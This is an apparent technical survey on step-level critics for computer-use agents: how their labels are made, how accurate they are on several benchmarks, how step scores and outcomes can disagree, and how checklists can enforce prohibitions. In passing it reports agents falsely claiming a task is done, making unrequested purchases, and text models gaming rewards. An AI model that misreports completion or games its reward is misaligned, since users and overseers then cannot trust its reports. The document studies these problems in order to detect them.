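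The teachers' own mistakes are the larger concern. Wan and colleagues tested their method with Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model than the one that produced the training data. On their human-labeled benchmark, only 48.7% of the steps the method flagged as wrong were wrong, and it found 43.0% of the wrong steps. The training labels are probably more accurate than this, because the benchmark includes trajectories on which the teachers had low confidence. Even so, a critic trained to imitate these labels cannot distinguish the correct ones from the mistakes.

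The trained 9B model reached a step-level F1 of 38.0, compared with 45.7 for the large models and 27.3 for an untrained 8B model in the same framework. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from the newer base model. Distillation seems to transfer much of the skill at a far lower running cost, but people still need to check its labels if teacher errors matter.

### Continuing from the same step

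Labels can also come from continuing from a step and checking whether the attempt succeeds, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Xiao and colleagues adapted that method to phones. They counted every step of a successful trajectory as correct. For failed trajectories, the agent made five new attempts from each intermediate step, and the step counted as correct if at least one attempt succeeded.

This method can identify good steps in failed runs. In the headphone run that ends with "Buy now", the search and the price filter would count as correct because the agent could still complete the task from there, but "Buy now" would count as wrong because no continuation can undo the purchase.

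The rule often counts a mistake as correct when the agent can recover from it. If the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding after a bad click, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five continuations will succeed and the click will count as correct. A good step on a hard task may leave the agent with only a 10% chance of succeeding. There is then a 59% chance that all five continuations will fail and the step will count as wrong. Steps 3 to 5 of the successful headphone run would count as correct without any continuations, even if some of the clicks were wasted.

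More continuations would allow a finer judgment, but detecting smaller changes takes many more of them. In the invented figures from earlier for the headphone run, the chance of success fell from 68% to 60% when the agent found the unfavorable returns policy. Detecting that drop with a threshold of two standard errors would take about 290 continuations from before the discovery and another 290 from after it.

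Running even five continuations from each intermediate point is slow when every continuation needs a live application. An eight-step run has seven intermediate points, so it needs 35 continuations. If the developer resets the app each time and replays the earlier steps, each continuation takes about eight actions, or about 280 for the whole run. At an assumed 5 seconds per action and 30 seconds per reset, labeling the run takes about 41 minutes. A person who spent 30 seconds on each step would label it in 4 minutes.

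Saved snapshots remove the replaying but not the resets, so the time falls only to about 29 minutes. Without snapshots, labeling a 20-step run would take almost three and a half hours, since a longer run has more starting points and each continuation takes longer, and labeling 10,000 eight-step runs would occupy one device for about 284 days. Running many emulators in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

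Each continuation must also be judged a success or a failure. Xiao and colleagues used their own reward model to identify successful trajectories during this practice. If the model labels a failed run as successful, every step of that run enters the training data as correct, and the next version of the critic is trained on that error.

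## How accurate are step judgments?

Step critics are fairly good at picking the best of several proposed actions, but much worse at finding the few wrong steps in a finished run. WebArbiter ranks the preferred action first on about three quarters of the steps in its own benchmark. SeekJudge-9B finds only a third of the wrong steps in a set of hard trajectories, and most of the steps it flags are correct. These figures are hard to compare because the tests require different kinds of judgment.

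| Test | The critic's task | Size | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPRMBench | Rank the preferred action above four others before any of them runs | 1,150 steps | 20% right |
| *CUARewardBench* | Label selected actions right or wrong after they ran | 346 actions | About half right |
| CUAStepBench | Find the wrong steps among all the executed ones | 5,634 steps | About 9% of flagged steps are wrong |

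Ranking is the easiest task because exactly one of the five actions counts as right, and the critic only has to score it above the others. It doesn't matter if all the scores are too high. To label single actions, the critic also needs a cutoff between right and wrong. In a complete run, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by about ten to one, so a critic can flag more correct steps than wrong ones even if it flags only a small share of the correct ones.

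### Ranking five actions

Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench from successful runs in AgentRewardBench, an existing collection of web agents' attempts. They treated the action from the successful run as the preferred one and used several models to generate the rejected alternatives. They then used rules, expert checks and a targeted audit to remove alternatives that would also have worked.

The benchmark has two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons between a preferred and a rejected action that the critic gets right. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of steps at which the critic ranks the preferred action above all four alternatives. The table gives best-of-N accuracy for each environment and the averages for both measures. AssistantBench consists of open-ended tasks on real websites.

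| Critic | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% | 82.1% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 89.2% |

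GPT-4o judges slightly more pairs of actions correctly than GPT-5, but it ranks the preferred action first less often because its mistakes are spread over more steps. For an agent that has to pick one of several proposals, best-of-N accuracy, which measures how often the preferred action is ranked first, is more useful than pairwise accuracy.

WebArbiter was trained on data from Mind2Web, and most of its nine-point lead over GPT-5 comes from that environment. Averaged over the other three environments, WebArbiter scores 69.6% and GPT-5 66.5%. The difference is about 8 steps out of 443, and GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena.

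Another result from the same paper shows that a high Mind2Web score can be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of WebArbiter on written reasoning without explicit principles. It scored 94.3% on Mind2Web, higher than the full WebArbiter, but only 41.5% on WebArena, slightly below the 42.8% of the model they started from.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out Mind2Web for this reason and tested newer general-purpose models on the other three environments. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 68.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 65.9%, although neither is its maker's strongest model. A 9B critic that Peng and colleagues trained reached 68.3%.

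Several quite different critics score between 66% and 70% on unfamiliar sites, and wrong labels may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues checked 100 pairs from WebArbiter's training data by hand and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid. Their own training data, which they had filtered with a stronger model, still had 12 such errors per 100 pairs. The benchmark's labels are probably cleaner because experts checked them, but any valid actions still labeled as rejected limit how high a good critic can score.

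Having to guess where a click will lead probably also makes a critic less accurate. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports on a critic that also receives a prediction of the page each action would produce. The critic outperformed the proprietary models it was compared with and was competitive with WebArbiter, although it was trained without written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

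### How errors add up over a trajectory

Even a small error rate per step leaves few trajectories without a wrong judgment. If a critic is right on a share p of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all n steps correctly is

P(all correct) = pⁿ.

If errors are independent, a critic with 95% accuracy per step judges all ten steps of a trajectory correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This falls to 36% for 20 steps and to 6% for 55 steps, the average length in OSWorld-Pro. To judge all ten steps correctly in nine trajectories out of ten, the critic would need about 99% accuracy per step.

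Real errors are partly correlated. WebArbiter's pairwise accuracy is 89.2%, so if its errors were independent, the preferred action would win all four comparisons on 63% of steps. It does so on 74.6%. The mistakes cluster on difficult steps. They may also cluster in particular trajectories, since a critic that misunderstands the task will probably misjudge many of its steps. More trajectories would then be free of errors than if errors were independent, but the rest would contain more wrong judgments on average.

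The effect of a wrong judgment depends on how developers use the critic. At run time, choosing "Buy now" over "Add to basket" ruins the headphone task, while choosing the wrong product page only adds a few steps. In training, one wrong score affects how strongly the method reinforces one step, and other attempts at the same task may offset the error.

### Labeling selected desktop actions

*CUARewardBench* (ICML 2026) uses OSWorld trajectories from seven agents across ten categories of software. It includes only runs of fewer than 25 steps and excludes tasks that either no agent or nearly every agent solved. From these runs, it selects 182 good and 164 bad actions that were critical to the result.

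The actions were chosen to be hard to judge. A "key good action" greatly improves the chance of success but is not an obvious choice, while a "key bad action" does serious damage but looks reasonable. Always answering "good" would be right 52.6% of the time. SE-WSM-7B, a critic trained for computer-use agents, scored only 54.9%, slightly less than the general model it was built from. Its training data covered 43 Chrome tasks.

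The score also depends on the prompt template. With the OpenCUA-Reflector template, the critic sees the run only up to the step it is judging. With the SE-WSM template, it sees the whole run and also has to identify redundant steps, find the first error and suggest a better action. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Shang and colleagues report.

| Critic | Good actions rejected (of 182) | Bad actions accepted (of 164) | Overall accuracy |
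|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCUA-Reflector | 14 | 63 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, SE-WSM | 64 | 23 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, OpenCUA-Reflector | 9 | 104 | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SE-WSM | 55 | 46 | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | 22 | 43 | 81.3% |

GPT-5 misses 40 fewer errors with the second template than with the first, but raises 50 more false alarms. Overall accuracy changes by less than three points, which hides most of this difference. A critic that can't detect an action's consequences tends to accept bad actions that look reasonable. A critic instructed to check for several kinds of fault detects more of the consequences, but is also more likely to reject good actions.

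A developer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. If they use the critic to select steps for an agent to imitate, accepting a bad action is worse than rejecting a good one, because the agent will copy the bad action, whereas a rejection only wastes an example. If the critic can interrupt a live agent, frequent false alarms could make the critic unusable.

The adaptive-group critic raises 33 fewer false alarms and misses 3 fewer errors than the same model with the SE-WSM template, which is good evidence that the method adds something to the underlying model. Its lead over GPT-5 is only about 12 actions out of 346, and Shang and colleagues compared versions of their method on those same actions, so the ranking could change on a new set.

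Another option is to let the critic abstain. *CUARewardBench* combines three critics, built from two models and both templates, and gives a verdict only when all three agree. The ensemble's verdicts were right 81.7% of the time when it called an action good and 85.1% of the time when it called one bad. But it reached a verdict on only about 156 of the 346 actions and correctly identified 40 of the 164 bad ones. *CUARewardBench* argues that reliable rewards matter more than complete ones, because an agent can always collect more attempts. It does not test this in training, and if the critics disagree mainly about unusual steps, extra attempts won't supply the missing verdicts.

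### Finding rare errors among all steps

CUAStepBench, which Wan and colleagues released in July 2026, has a human label for every executed step. It covers 278 deliberately hard tasks in 177 applications on phones, desktops and the web. About 500 of its 5,634 steps are wrong, an average of just under two errors per 20-step trajectory.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a critic that labels every step "correct" is right 91% of the time and finds nothing. Wan and colleagues instead report recall, the share of wrong steps that the critic finds, and precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. SeekJudge-9B has a recall of 33.1% and a precision of 44.5%. Applied to 500 errors, this means:

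- It finds 0.331 × 500 ≈ 165 errors and misses about 335.
- It flags 165 / 0.445 ≈ 370 steps in total.
- About 205 of those flagged steps are correct.

Its accuracy works out at 90.4%, slightly below that of the critic that never objects to anything.

The next table gives the same calculation for other critics. Wan and colleagues added SeekJudge's step-classification prompt to CUAJudge, which judges whole trajectories.

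| Critic | Recall | Precision | Errors found | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% | 66.7% | 63 | 31 |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 49.5% | 153 | 156 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 33.1% | 44.5% | 165 | 205 |
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 43.0% | 48.7% | 215 | 226 |
| Adaptive groups, Qwen3.6-27B | 57.2% | 30.6% | 286 | 649 |

The adaptive-group critic finds about 120 more errors than SeekJudge-9B but wrongly flags about 440 more correct steps, nearly four for each additional error found. Their F1 scores are close, at 39.9 and 38.0 respectively. The larger SeekJudge system finds 50 more errors than the 9B version with only about 20 more false alarms, so a stronger model is better at telling errors from correct steps, rather than just flagging more steps.

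### Why precision falls so far

The adaptive-group critic was right about 84% of the actions it rejected in *CUARewardBench*, compared with 30.6% here. Most of the drop comes from how rare errors are. If b is the share of steps that are wrong, h the share of wrong steps the critic flags, and f the share of correct steps it flags, then

precision = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

In *CUARewardBench*, 47% of the actions were bad, and this critic flagged 73.9% of the bad actions (h) and 12.2% of the correct ones (f). At the same h and f, its precision would fall to about 37% in CUAStepBench, where only 8.9% of the steps were wrong. Its actual precision there was lower, at 30.6%, mainly because it found a smaller share of the errors. It flagged 12.6% of the correct steps, almost the same share as in CUARewardBench.

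That share is surprisingly high, because most correct steps in a complete run are routine and should be easier to judge than the less obvious good actions selected for *CUARewardBench*. A difference in definitions may explain part of it. The human labels in CUAStepBench count a harmless detour as correct, but the adaptive-group method scores a redundant step below its 0.4 cutoff. Some of the 649 false alarms may therefore be redundant steps that the critic identified correctly.

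### What the errors mean for training

If a training method penalizes every step that SeekJudge-9B flags, 55% of the penalties go to correct steps. The reward can still be useful, because the critic flags 33% of wrong steps and only 4% of correct ones. A wrong step is therefore about eight times as likely to be penalized as a correct one. For the adaptive-group critic, the ratio is about four and a half.

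With enough attempts, these differences can improve the agent, provided the false alarms are spread fairly evenly over the correct actions. For example, if the critic occasionally misreads a screenshot and flags a correct search for headphones, the search's average score stays high because most attempts contain the same search without the flag.

Repeated false alarms are more harmful than scattered ones. If a critic hasn't learned that a task requires a particular menu, it will flag that menu in every attempt, and more attempts will only teach the agent to avoid it more consistently. This risk is realistic. *CUARewardBench* examined 53 wrong verdicts that one model gave on whole trajectories and traced 8 of them to gaps in the model's knowledge of the software. Precision and recall don't show whether false alarms are scattered or repeated, so researchers would also have to report errors by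 type of action and application.

Missed errors also limit the benefit of step-level rewards. A CUAStepBench trajectory contains 1.8 errors on average. SeekJudge-9B finds 0.6 of them and wrongly flags 0.7 correct steps, while the adaptive-group critic finds 1.0 and wrongly flags 2.3. Neither comes close to marking exactly where a run went wrong, which is the main reason to use a step-level reward.

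### How far the results apply

Wan and colleagues chose the CUAStepBench tasks by running their own judge, SeekJudge, with its large teacher models on more than 300 candidates and keeping those where it was not confident of either success or failure. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on ordinary tasks. The effect on comparisons between critics is less clear. The filter hurts SeekJudge by keeping cases that were difficult for it, but helps it by removing cases where it was confidently wrong.

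Wan and colleagues did not select the cases in AgentRewardBench, so it can partly test whether their selection created SeekJudge-9B's lead over CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. The lead grew from 5.7 to 14.0 points of F1 on AgentRewardBench, so the selection probably didn't create it. But that comparison concerns verdicts on whole trajectories, and AgentRewardBench has no step labels.

The reliability of the step labels is also uncertain. The same annotator checked every label twice, and a review with OpenAI's Codex led to 12 corrections. That is 4.3% of the 278 trajectories, which suggests that the review covered the trajectory verdicts rather than the steps. An independent expert who judged all the trajectories without seeing the labels agreed with 80.9% of the verdicts. No one has published a comparable human score for the steps, so it is unclear how far a better critic could raise F1 above 38.0.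 In OSWorld-Pro, annotators had detailed written rules and agreed closely on which steps made progress.

Leakage, where a critic is exposed to test information beforehand, seems to be a smaller problem for the step scores, since SeekJudge-9B trained on different tasks. Wan and colleagues fitted the formula for trajectory verdicts partly on CUAStepBench, but the step labels don't use that formula, and fitting it without the tested cases barely changed the verdicts. However, CUAStepBench has a similar mix of platforms to the training data, so its scores may be weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of software. The trajectories behind *CUARewardBench* were already public in 2025, so newer models could have seen them in training.

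The tested critics and agents are also dated. The agents in *CUARewardBench* solved between 26% and 51% of OSWorld tasks, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. A current frontier model might well be a better critic, although GPT-5.6-Sol was still clearly worse than people at recognizing progress in OSWorld-Pro. If developers keep the same critic while the agent improves, the critic's task gets harder because errors become rarer and probably less obvious. If the share of wrong steps in CUAStepBench were halved and SeekJudge-9B kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall from 44.5% to about 28%.

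## When do step judgments and final outcomes disagree?

When step judgments and final outcomes disagree, often both are right, because a run can succeed despite a bad step or fail after mostly good ones. In other cases, either the step critic or the outcome judge has made a mistake. Developers can learn about the agent from disagreements where both are right, but a mistaken verdict puts an error into the reward.

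### Four combinations

The table shows how the headphone task could produce each combination of step scores and outcome.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high step scores | The agent takes the direct five-step route | The agent makes one wrong entry near the end, or forgets a requirement |
| Several low step scores | The agent recovers from a detour, or finds the only route by exploring | The agent searches for speakers and scrolls until it runs out of steps |

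In the eight-step run from earlier, the agent took a detour but still succeeded. The two steps of opening the $79 pair and going back deserved their lower scores, and the run still counts as a success because the right pair ended up in the basket.

They are also both correct if the agent takes the direct route but types "2" into the quantity box before clicking "Add to basket". The user asked for one pair, so that single step makes the run fail. If the critic gives that step 0 and the other five steps 1, the run averages 0.83. The successful run with the detour averaged 0.81 on the invented scores from earlier, so ranking by average step score would put the failed run first.

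Now suppose the agent searches, sets the price filter, opens the $79 pair and adds it to the basket without checking the returns policy. Each click looks plausible on its own screen, so a critic that no longer accounts for the returns requirement will score all four steps highly. Because the pair is unsuitable, the final outcome is correctly judged a failure, and the critic should have given the last step a low score.

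An omission can be harder to attribute to a step. If the agent finds the $89 pair but stops without adding it, none of its clicks was wrong. Wan and colleagues classify this as a "false claim". When no earlier wrong action caused the failure, their critic gives the agent's claim that it has finished the same 0.15 penalty as a wrong action.

The critic can also give a necessary step a low score. Suppose the shop's product pages don't mention returns, and the agent opens a "Help" page that lists the brands with free returns. A critic with the checklist "search, filter, find a pair, add it" might score this click low because it leads away from the products. If the policy appears only in that list, the click was necessary. The detour also got low scores, but the agent could have completed the task without it.

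### Bad steps in successes, good steps in failures

The annotators of *CUARewardBench* deliberately labeled some bad actions in successful trajectories and some good actions in failed ones. The benchmark has 182 good and 164 bad actions, and 139 successful and 133 failed trajectories. It breaks these totals down by software category but not by action label and trajectory outcome together, so they don't show how many action labels differ from the outcome.

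These labels make the test harder to game. If every good action came from a successful run and every bad one from a failed run, a critic could get a perfect score by guessing each run's outcome correctly and giving all its actions the same label. Such a critic would be useless for credit assignment because it would repeat the outcome reward at every step.

Step correctness and trajectory success are related, but neither determines the other. Bad actions lower the chance of success by definition, so they should be more common in failed runs. But if a bad click lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%, the agent will still succeed more often than not. *CUARewardBench* calls the two judgments "orthogonal", which is too strong if it means unrelated.

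### Which step caused the failure?

When a run fails, developers most need to know which step went wrong. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) marked that step in 204 failed OSWorld trajectories, which form the CUAErrorBench benchmark. Annotators worked backward from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that were wrong only because of an earlier one.

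In one task, the agent had to make a line chart of monthly sales. At step 21 it assumed that "Points and Lines" was selected, although the screen showed "Points Only". It then completed the chart wizard and got a chart without lines. The later steps followed a sensible procedure with the wrong setting, so a critic that judged them one at a time might score them highly.

Two annotators labeled each trajectory and chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing them. That is high for runs of up to 50 steps, but both annotators could see a model's proposed diagnosis while they worked, which may have led them to the same step.

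Over half of the failures (110) came from errors in reasoning and control. In 11 of these, the agent ignored an explicit requirement, and in 18 it misjudged whether it had finished. Another 36 failures came from misreading the screen and 25 from faulty clicking or typing.

Models were much worse than people at finding the step where a failed run went wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 144 failures by an agent that also used Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When given the whole trajectory in one prompt, the models found the exact step in 21% to 24% of cases. With CUADebugger, a system that lets a model inspect the screenshots before and after any step it chooses, they found it in 25% to 29% of cases. They came within two steps in 45% to 48%, which could still help a person review a run. But the best result for naming both the exact step and the detailed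 cause was 19.4%.

To test whether a diagnosis helps, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the agent try again. In one experiment, it restarted just before the step that caused the failure, and in the other, it continued from where the failed run had ended. The table shows how many of the 144 tasks it then completed.

| Guidance for the new attempt | Restart before the error | Continue from the end |
|---|---|---|
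| History of the failed run only | 20 (13.9%) | 18 (12.5%) |
| Instruction to diagnose itself | 22 (15.3%) | 20 (13.9%) |
| A model's diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) | 31 (21.5%) |
| A model's diagnosis, plus lessons from other failures | 43 (29.9%) | 37 (25.7%) |
| A person's diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) | 42 (29.2%) |

About two thirds of the tasks still failed even after a person diagnosed the error and the agent restarted at the right place. A review of the new attempts found that the agent avoided the original error in 75 of them but completed only 46 tasks, so at least 29 attempts failed for some other reason. Marking one decisive mistake is useful, but many runs have other obstacles later.

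The effect of the diagnosis itself is uncertain. The runs guided by a diagnosis also received automatic screen descriptions and suggested click positions, which the history-only runs did not, so some of the rise from about 14% to 30% may come from this extra help. The conditions in the restart experiment also differed in prompt format and in whether a person or a model picked the restart point, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe those results as a comparison of whole packages.

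The model's diagnosis worked nearly as well as the person's, even though models rarely found the exact step. An approximate location may be enough if the advice about what to do differently is sound. The agent also did almost as well continuing from the end as restarting, which suggests that many of these errors were reversible, unlike a mistaken purchase.

### When the outcome verdict is wrong

An agent can complete a task and still fail the outcome check. Wan and colleagues had Codex judge about 1,000 trajectories from OmniGUIRewardBench, whose success labels come from rule-based checks. Codex disagreed with the label on 71 of them. A person reviewed those cases without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the rule-based label on 23.

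The rule was therefore wrong in about two thirds of the disputed cases, but these 48 errors are only about 5% of the collection. The review also left out cases where Codex and the rule agreed, so it could not reveal errors they shared. Codex was wrong in a third of the disputes, so replacing the rule's verdicts with Codex's would introduce new errors.

Rules give wrong results for several reasons. An instruction may have valid answers that the programmer didn't list. An app update can break the code that reads the app's internal state, and changes to a live website can make the stored answer out of date. The audit by Gan and colleagues found similar false rejections on WebArena-Lite, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed 10 of their 204 failures to a faulty task description or check.

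Model judges, on the other hand, can miss evidence that never appears on the screen. In an example from *CUARewardBench*, an agent compressed an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, an image editor. The judge could not confirm this because the screenshots didn't show the file size, which a program can read directly.

Human verdicts can be wrong too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that people had labeled successful and rejected 8 of them. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the benchmark's runs labeled successful, but some of their rejections may therefore have been correct.

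### Separate scores for process and outcome

Some disagreements remain even when every judge is right, so Rosset and colleagues give each attempt two scores. Their system, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, with a maximum number of points for each. The process score is

process score = points earned / maximum points,

where both totals include only the criteria that apply. If the instruction says what to do when an item is unavailable, for example, that criterion counts only if the item is unavailable. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score covers a whole attempt by subgoal, so it is coarser than a score for every click.

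Suppose the shop requires a login before the agent can add the headphones to the basket, and the user hasn't supplied a password. The agent finds the right pair, then stops and reports the problem. It gets a process score of 1, but the outcome is a failure because the basket is empty. If there were only one score, a 0 would penalize the agent for a good search, and a 1 would count an unfinished task as done.

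The verifier deducts process points for choosing the wrong product, making claims without evidence, or giving up after a single failed attempt, but not for obstacles the agent can't control, such as a login page or an out-of-stock item. An unrequested purchase, such as a warranty, almost always makes the outcome a failure but removes only part of the process score.

It also tries to avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two pop groups had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but it lost no more for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Because the final answer was still wrong, a run like this can have a fairly high process score and a failed outcome.

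Across two agents and three benchmarks, the share of runs the verifier judged successful was 8 to 24 percentage points higher for process than for outcome. With GPT-5 on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, it was 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome. Obstacles such as login pages probably don't explain the whole gap. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a success when they compare the verifier's judgments with people's. If they used the same cutoff here, a run could lose a fifth of its points on the one criterion that decided the outcome and still pass on process.

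Cohen's kappa measured the agreement between the verifier's judgments and human labels on two sets of trajectories. Two people labeled each trajectory in the external set.

| Judgment | Verifier and people, 140 internal runs | Verifier and people, 106 external runs | Two people, external runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Process | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.45 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is reasonable for process, which people find harder to judge consistently, but weaker for outcome. The 0.58 comes from labels that the annotators finalized after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The verifier's kappa was only 0.39 against the labels they gave beforehand, compared with 0.57 between the two annotators. The lead researcher also used the internal set to develop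 the verifier, so it is not an independent test.

The earlier labels were not necessarily better, though. The annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator admitted to having given too much credit to work that looked methodical, a mistake step critics can also make. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose a car while a cheaper one was visible in the results. Some changes may reflect deference to the verifier, but the change to this verdict corrected a real oversight.

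### How to diagnose a disagreement

When step scores are high and success is low, the outcome check is the first thing to inspect. A faulty check can make a capable agent look bad, and reviewing a few final states takes little time. Developers can work through the failed runs with the highest step scores in this order:

1. Compare the final state with the instruction by hand. If the agent did what the user asked, fix the check.
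2. If the failure is real, look for an obstacle outside the agent's control, such as a login page or an impossible task.
3. Compare the result with each requirement. Common problems at this stage include a wrong final choice, an unrequested extra, and an answer that the agent found but never gave to the user.
4. Trace the problem back to the earliest step that introduced it, and look up that step's score. If the score is low, the critic caught the error but the average hid it. If it is high, the critic missed the error, and the next thing to check is whether it could see the necessary evidence.

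If no single step stands out, a successful run of the same task can help show where the failed run went wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed web runs wherever they reach the same state and compares what the agents did next. The failing agent may have taken a wrong branch, finished too early, or continued when it should have finished. For most agents, the first wrong step was usually opening the wrong item's page.

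*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that failed runs by two small agents were about 2.8 and 2.5 times as long as successful ones and generally contained more repeated actions. A critic that rewards repeated clicks could therefore give a stalled run a high score. But a sizable share of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done, so checking only for loops would miss many failures.

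When step scores are low and success is high, developers should first confirm that the successes are real, because model judges can accept failed runs. On WebVoyager's live-website tasks, the benchmark's own judge accepted 90.6% of GPT-5's runs, while the verifier that Rosset and colleagues built accepted 71.0%.

If the successes are real, the lowest-scoring steps show whether the agent is wasteful or the critic is too strict. Repeated misclicks are a weakness even if the agent eventually recovers. Wang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 often failed at basic operations such as clicking the right coordinates.

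A low-scoring action that appears mainly in successful runs suggests a problem with the critic. Suppose 6 of 20 attempts at the headphone task open the "Help" page and 5 of them succeed, while only 2 of the other 14 do. The page may well be necessary, but more careful agents may also be more likely to open it. To find out, developers can restore the screen before that click and run several continuations with the page available and several with it blocked.

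## Can a checklist enforce user constraints and safety conditions?

A checklist can include a prohibition, but a critic that averages its items can't enforce it, because progress on other items offsets the violation. Enforcement requires either a rule that makes a violation override progress or a check before the agent acts. No published work appears to test constraint items inside a step-level reward for GUI agents, so the evidence comes from benchmarks, guard models and experiments with other kinds of agents.

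### Three kinds of item

The headphone task contains three kinds of requirement, which become true or false in different ways.

| Kind of item | Example | When it has to be true | When a critic can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to reach once | A pair is in the basket | From some step onward | As soon as the agent reaches it |
| Property of the result | The pair costs under $100 | At the end | Once the agent has chosen a pair |
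| Condition that holds throughout | Do not buy; leave other items unchanged | At every step | A violation at once, full compliance only at the end |

Web-Shepherd's labels (Yes, In Progress and No) suit goals, which an agent approaches and then reaches. They fit properties such as "under $100" less well, because a product either meets the limit or doesn't, and the correct label can change whenever the agent opens another product.

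Checklist labels such as "Yes" and "No" don't fit conditions like "Do not buy". "Yes" means that some action has satisfied the item, but a prohibition is satisfied before the agent does anything, and the agent can only break it. A critic might therefore answer "Yes" from the first step or "No" until the last. More suitable labels would be "not violated so far", "violated" and "can't tell".

Some conditions also depend on several steps together. As *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) puts it, "compliance is not a local property of single steps". For example, with a total budget of $100, each of three $40 purchases looks acceptable on its own, but the third takes the total over the limit.

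### The averaging problem

Suppose each product on the results page has two buttons, "Add to basket" and "Buy now", the second of which adds the product to the basket and orders it in one click. The agent has already searched and set the price filter. The checklist has five equally weighted items: search for headphones, stay under $100, find a pair with free returns, put one pair in the basket, and do not buy.

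The listing for the $89 pair mentions free returns, so a critic could mark the first four checklist items as met if the agent clicks "Buy now". The click violates the fifth item and scores 4/5 = 0.8. Opening the product page to read the details violates no item but leaves the ones on returns and the basket pending, so it scores 3/5 = 0.6. The critic therefore ranks the forbidden purchase higher. Half credit for the two pending items would only bring the scores level.

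Giving the prohibition more weight helps. If the prohibition counts w times as much as each other item, the purchase scores 4/(4 + w) and opening the page scores (2 + w)/(4 + w), so the compliant action scores higher when w is above 2. If the agent has not completed any goals yet, w has to be above 4 for compliance to score higher. But with w = 5, each goal is worth only 1/9 of the score, and an agent that has done nothing gets 5/9, or 0.56.

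### Four remedies

The alternative is to take the prohibition out of the average. Let p be the average over the four other items, and c the critic's estimate of the probability that the action breaks no condition. There are then four options:

- A veto sets the score to 0 if c is below a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Multiplication gives p × c.
- A separate penalty gives p − λ(1 − c), where λ sets its size.
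- A check before irreversible actions leaves the score alone but pauses the agent until someone approves the click.

The next table applies them to invented values. For "Buy now", p is 1 and c is 0.1. For opening the product page, p is 0.5 and c is 0.98. The last column shows a false alarm, in which the critic misclassifies "Add to basket" as a purchase (p = 1, c = 0.3).

| Method | Buy now | Open the product page | Add to basket (false alarm) |
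|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five items | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | −0.80 | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Check before acting | Paused, user refuses | Runs | Paused, user approves |

The veto, multiplication and the large penalty all stop the purchase, but they also rule out the best action because of the false alarm. With the small penalty, the agent chooses the best action despite the false alarm, but it would choose the purchase if it had not also proposed "Add to basket". Checking with the user works in all three cases, provided the user is available and reads the question.

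False alarms do more harm when one flag affects a whole attempt. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, in a 20-step run. A veto on the whole trajectory would give 64% of compliant runs a reward of zero. A veto on single steps would remove the reward from one step per run on average, and a penalty would subtract up to λ from that step's reward. If the agent pauses only for flagged actions that are irreversible, and the task has two irreversible actions, about 10% of runs would include a needless question.

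Developers already use vetoes to score whole attempts. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, multiplies a weighted average of its criteria by a gate that is 0 if the attempt fails any mandatory requirement. *CARE* (2026) uses the same formula to stop text models from gaming their reward.

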